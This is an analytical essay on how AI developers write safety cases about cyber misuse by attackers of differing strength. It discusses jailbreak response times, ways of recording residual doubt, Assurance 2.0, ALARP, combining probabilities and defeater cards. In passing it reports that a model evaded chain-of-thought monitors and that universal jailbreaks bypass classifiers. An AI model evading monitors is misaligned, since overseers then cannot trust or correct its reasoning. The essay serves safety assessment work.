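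The developer in the simulation has three months to respond because the attacks are slow. Clymer and colleagues expect that a novice may need months to cause large-scale harm, and concede that a one-month response would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone do it within days.

Many cyberattacks are fast in this sense. In OpenAI's test, Astra took 41 hours in all to produce a working chain of exploits for the official release of a browser. An attacker who had prepared everything else could attack soon afterwards.

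Suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success once the safeguards have failed, and each success causes $100 million of damage. If an attack takes 90 days and the developer responds within a month of the failure, attempts that begin after the failure cause no harm before the response. If an attack takes two days, expected damage accrues at $200 million a year starting two days after the failure, and totals about $15 million by the end of the month. If news of the jailbreak prompts 100 attempts in that month, expected damage rises to about $1 billion.

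A developer would have to respond within hours to attacks this fast. OpenAI has a team that investigates newly discovered jailbreaks around the clock, but it can't start until somebody discovers the jailbreak. Automatic classifiers can block a request within seconds, but a universal jailbreak gets past them. A separate monitor that works differently might still catch the attack, but the developer would have to show that the same jailbreak doesn't defeat both. If the attacker is a state, showing this again requires estimating what the attacker can do.

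## How the remaining doubt is stated and defended

Even with extensive tests, safeguards and access checks, a developer cannot confirm some of its assumptions about attackers. It can handle this doubt by excluding an attacker from its safety case, leaving a defeater open, relying on expert judgement, using a graded phrase such as "unlikely", or giving a probability. It can use any of these honestly, but some give readers much more to check than others.

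### Five ways to write down a doubt

Anthropic stated openly that it did not claim its 2025 security protections would stop states that target it with novel methods. An exclusion is easier to miss when a document covers other attackers and doesn't mention the excluded ones. Goemans and colleagues work through their cyber argument for only one attacker, and say of their list of risk models that "we do not aim to be exhaustive". That is reasonable in a template. In a real safety case, a reader could find the missing attackers by comparing the list with RAND's scale, but would have to trust the developer that they didn't matter.

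An open defeater is more informative because it identifies the weak point. Goemans and colleagues concede that a state's private data on software flaws "undermines the evidentiary value of fine-tuning efforts by the evaluator". Readers can see that this affects the elicitation claim and ask whether the proposed remedy, a conservative threshold, is conservative enough. However, stating a defeater doesn't show how serious it is. Goemans and colleagues call for research on the relative importance of defeaters, since a plain list doesn't distinguish fatal flaws from minor ones.

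For many claims about attackers, the only evidence is an expert's opinion. Under the template, a developer would "draw on prior research and expert input" to choose risk models, and could ask experts to estimate how well a given attacker would do on the exercises. If the developer publishes the details, a reader can check who the experts are, who pays them and whether they disagreed. It is much harder to check whether they are right about what states can do, because an expert who has seen a state's tools may not be allowed to say so, and may give the same answer as one who is guessing.

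Developers' documents often use graded phrases. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, describes the model as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol". Readers can compare this claim with the published test results, but a state's specialists could still jailbreak a model within a week even if it is far more robust than its predecessor. The overview also describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", but doesn't specify which attackers have them.

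Some of these phrases are hedged twice. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI concluded that the risk "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks", partly because it had seen no sign of the model hiding one line of reasoning inside another. Readers can ask how hard OpenAI looked for such signs, but they can't tell whether "largely" means 60% of the risk or 99%.

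Vague wording has contributed to serious mistakes. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of the phrase "fair chance", which decision-makers understood in different ways before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. But numbers can mislead too. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had serious worries about its seals in cold weather, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

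In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to put probabilities on the template's defeaters. They had 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, act as a panel of experts. Each copy gave an estimate, saw a summary of the others' answers and could revise its own, for up to five rounds. The panel estimated a 69% chance that serious attacks stay undisclosed and a 73% chance that attackers' private data undermines the tests.

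A reader can rerun this procedure, which is an advantage over a private conversation with experts. Barrett and colleagues found that the panel was better calibrated than human forecasters on a selected set of questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. But the copies share the same training and have no access to state secrets, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent specialists would be. The method is consistent, with ten runs differing by only about five percentage points, but its estimates could still be wrong.

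The probability also depends on what is being estimated. Some serious attacks have certainly stayed undisclosed, as the history of EternalBlue shows, but a safety case needs the probability both that a state has an undisclosed method and that this model would help with it. That could be much lower than 69%.

### Which doubts may remain

A developer also needs a rule for deciding whether it can go ahead with a doubt unresolved. Bloomfield and Rushby provide one in Assurance 2.0, their method for writing and judging safety cases, which they introduced in a 2020 manifesto of the same name. Their *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) requires confidence to be "indefeasible", which means the developer must have examined every credible doubt thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision.

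When somebody raises a defeater against a claim, that claim and every claim that depends on it, including the top one, count as unsupported until the developer has dealt with the defeater. The developer can refute the defeater with evidence. If the defeater turns out to be true, the developer has to change the argument or the system, unless the flaw is insignificant enough to accept as a residual doubt.

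*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are only reasons to doubt it. The possibility that a state has a secret attack method is an undercutting defeater, because it weakens the evidence that the model doesn't help the state without giving any reason to think it does. The developer should therefore conclude only that it has not shown the model to be safe against states.

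A developer can hardly refute this defeater, because it would need to know what every capable state lacks. The developer might instead want to accept the defeater as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby allow this only if the likelihood that accepting the doubt is a mistake, combined with the worst consequences, falls below a threshold. They call a doubt above the threshold "significant" and require the developer to eliminate or mitigate it. Smaller doubts can remain if there are few enough. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking program might be acceptable, but not a hundred.

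By this standard, doubt about a state's secret methods is usually too serious to accept. The worst consequence could be a long shutdown of a water supply, and the developer has no good estimate of the likelihood. The developer could change the system, for example by withholding help with exploits from public users. It could also narrow the top claim from "no unacceptable cyber risk" to "no unacceptable cyber risk from criminals and amateurs". The narrower claim still excludes states, but it does so honestly because anyone who reads the conclusion can see the exclusion.

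Barrett and colleagues ran into a related problem with attacks that nobody has yet imagined. If a developer doubts that its monitoring would catch these attacks fast enough after release, Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to assess the risk, but it can't assess the harm from an attack it can't describe. They suggest a new category, "contextual doubt", for uncertainties outside the developer's control, and they suggest emphasizing resilience more. The new category doesn't make the risk easier to estimate. Resilience is more promising, since a water company that can run its pumps by hand limits the damage from many kinds of attack, including secret ones.

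### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety regulation also requires the remaining risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Feakins and colleagues explain that whoever is responsible may stop reducing a risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and would halve the $10 billion of damage that a state attack would cause. If there is a 1% chance of such an attack in a year, the safeguard prevents $50 million of expected damage a year, and the developer should adopt it. If the chance is one in 100,000, it prevents only $50,000. The cost is then 400 times the benefit, and the developer could reasonably refuse.

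Under the rule that a developer must add a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, the decision depends on a probability that the developer doesn't know. A developer that can't estimate the benefit can't show that the cost is grossly disproportionate, so uncertainty about attackers' capabilities is a reason to add the safeguard. Assurance 2.0 also doesn't let a developer treat ignorance as evidence of safety.

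But a developer might follow this rule, doing everything practicable, and still have a model that greatly helps a hostile state. Feakins and colleagues write that regulators, users and developers all need to decide how much residual risk they will tolerate. For a misuse risk, the people who would lose their water should also help decide, even though they may never have used the model.

### How doubts add up

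Small doubts add up when a safety case needs many claims to be true at once. If five independent claims are each 95% likely, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

Barrett and colleagues did this calculation in reverse for a small part of the cyber template, the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. This part has only seven components, far fewer than a complete safety case, but the developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each to be 95% confident in the claim. They doubted that anyone could reach such confidence about uncertain future events.

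Claims about attackers are rarely independent, because money also buys skill and tools. Without assuming independence, the chance that all five claims are true could be anywhere from 75%, if no two are ever false together, to 95%, if they are always false together. Correlation therefore makes the overall figure look better. But if the claims always fail together, the remaining 5% is the chance that the attacker is stronger than expected in all five respects at once.

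Multiplying probabilities can also reward a developer for leaving things out because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, removing part of an argument raises the calculated confidence in its conclusion. A developer that deleted its awkward claim about states would get a higher number for an incomplete argument. In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending simple multiplication for general use because it doesn't account for why a claim was split into parts.

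Multiplying probabilities still suits a chain of steps that must all succeed. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby return to the seven-day claim, with illustrative figures of 48% for detecting the attack, 81% for then revising the safety case and 56% for then withdrawing the model. The chance that all three happen is exactly the product of these figures, about 22%.

Two independent lines of evidence for the same claim leave less doubt than either alone. If each leaves a 20% doubt, together they leave 4%. A developer that combines published reports of attacks with its red team's results may not get the full reduction, because both could miss the same secret method. If they always fail together, the doubt is still 20%.

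Some writers count defeaters instead. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure by Goodenough and colleagues that gives the number of resolved defeaters and the total. A developer that had resolved six of the cyber template's eight defeaters would write 6|8. This doesn't show which two remain. If they are the ones about secret attack methods and private training data, the safety case could be sound when the attacker is a novice but nearly worthless when the attacker is a state.

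### What the 2026 critique would change

Feakins and colleagues worry that AI safety cases will become "paper safety", documents that merely approve what a developer has already decided to do. One of their complaints in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* concerns the claim in Goemans and colleagues' template that the AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. The template includes monitoring and written protocols as evidence for this claim, but no argument connecting the evidence to it.

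The missing argument would have to explain why monitoring would detect a state attacker that is good at hiding, and why the developer would notice before serious harm occurred. Without that argument, a reader could accept that the monitoring exists and overlook how much the claim assumes about which attackers monitoring can catch.

The critique's main proposal is to maintain the safety case from a system's early design to its retirement. Developers would keep a hazard log, a running record of each danger and of who must act on it. A named "risk owner" would decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. In one example, a developer can't remove all knowledge of dangerous weapons from its training data, so it trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer adds further safeguards and records the remaining risk.

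The log and the risk owner would help considerably with doubts about attackers. Developers typically write a new system card for each model, and a doubt in one card can disappear from the next without anyone resolving it. An entry in a log would stay open until somebody closed it and gave a reason. A named owner would make it harder for a company to say later that nobody had decided to accept the risk.

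Working on safety from the start of development could reduce how much the developer needs to know about attackers. If a model never learns a dangerous skill, the attacker's other abilities matter less. Keeping a skill out of the model is harder for cyber misuse than for some weapons, because defenders need to be able to find flaws just as attackers do.

The proposals are less useful for estimating what an attacker can do. A hazard log contains only dangers that somebody has thought of, so a state's secret method could appear in it only as a general possibility. Feakins and colleagues organise their example around two hazards, dangerous weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model conceals aims that its developer did not intend. They expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for AI. Their process would make a developer record and take responsibility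 for its guess about attackers, but it might not improve the guess.

### False alarms and hidden risks

A developer that can't resolve its doubt about states might assume the worst or leave states out. Both choices can mislead.

Caution at every step quickly becomes extreme. If a developer estimates a risk by multiplying five quantities and deliberately sets each at twice its best guess, the result is 32 times its best estimate. Clymer and colleagues warned that evaluations this cautious could amount to crying wolf. Suppose 5 of 100 new models are dangerous, and a very cautious test flags all 5 along with 40 safe ones. Only one alarm in nine is correct. Developers and officials may start to ignore the alarms, and defenders lose access to 40 useful models for no benefit.

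Excluding states from a safety case can make it look far stronger than it is. For a claim that covers several separate dangers, Bloomfield and Rushby propose averaging the confidence in each part, weighted by its share of the total concern. Suppose a developer is 99% confident that its model is safe against novices, 95% against criminal groups and 50% against states, and that these attackers account for 10%, 30% and 60% of the concern. The developer's overall confidence is 68%. If it leaves out states and averages the rest, its confidence rises to 96%, although the model and the attackers haven't changed.

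Hidden exclusions are the more serious problem because they are harder to correct. If a false alarm leads to a restriction, customers will complain and outside researchers can test whether the restriction was necessary. But nobody complains about an attacker missing from a document, and a state that benefits from the omission will keep quiet. Precaution also doesn't always produce a false alarm, as OpenAI's early warning about Astra showed, though one case is little evidence of how often such warnings are correct.

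The objection to heavy conservatism still matters, partly because such conservatism can tempt developers to leave states out of the analysis. If a developer must assume that every state has the best imaginable secret tools, almost no capable model will pass. The developer would do better to include states, publish its best estimate alongside a conservative one, and explain which assumptions account for the difference. Readers could then see whether a high risk estimate comes from evidence or from several cautious assumptions.

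### A doubt written out in full

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) offer a standard form for recording a doubt, or defeater, based on a survey of 46 papers. The form has fields for the claim affected, the underlying assumptions, the severity of the problem, its triggers, the expertise of the people involved and the remaining risk. They found that several published defeaters were too general to be useful and amounted to "Unless it doesn't work."

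"Attackers may have unknown capabilities" is a doubt of this kind. It applies to every model and gives a developer nothing to act on. A checklist by Barrett and colleagues has a similar weakness, since a company could tick off an item on whether it has "accounted for evolving threat actor capabilities" after only a brief discussion.

Gohar and colleagues give the example of a card for a drone whose sensors sometimes disagree about nearby aircraft, and record on it that this happened in 15 of 100 test missions. A developer has no such figure for a state's secret methods, but it can still work out the consequences if such a method existed and decide in advance what new information would change its conclusion. Filling in the card doesn't ensure candor, and Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer records many trivial doubts and omits the serious ones.

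For the model in the water-supply example, a developer that took a state attacker seriously might write:

> The developer does not know whether any state has an unpublished method of attacking water companies that lacks only a step this model could supply. Its testers tried the five easiest routes they knew of, but had no access to secret methods. The claim that the tests include the easiest routes to serious damage depends on there being no such method. The developer treats this claim as unsupported for states, so it has limited the top claim of the safety case to amateurs, professional criminals and criminal syndicates (OC1 to OC3). Its best guess is that a state attempts such an attack once every five years, that a success would cause $2 billion of damage, and that the model raises the chance of success from 30% to 35%. This is an uplift of $20 million a year, below the developer's limit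 of $50 million. If a state has an unpublished method of this kind, the model might raise the chance to 60%. The uplift would then be $120 million a year, and the developer would withdraw the model from public use. The developer will reopen the case within seven days if a government warning, a leak or the investigation of an attack reveals an untested route. It will also review the case on 1 June 2027 if none of these happens, because a state would try to keep such a method hidden. The chief executive accepted the remaining risk on 1 December 2026 and is responsible for that decision.
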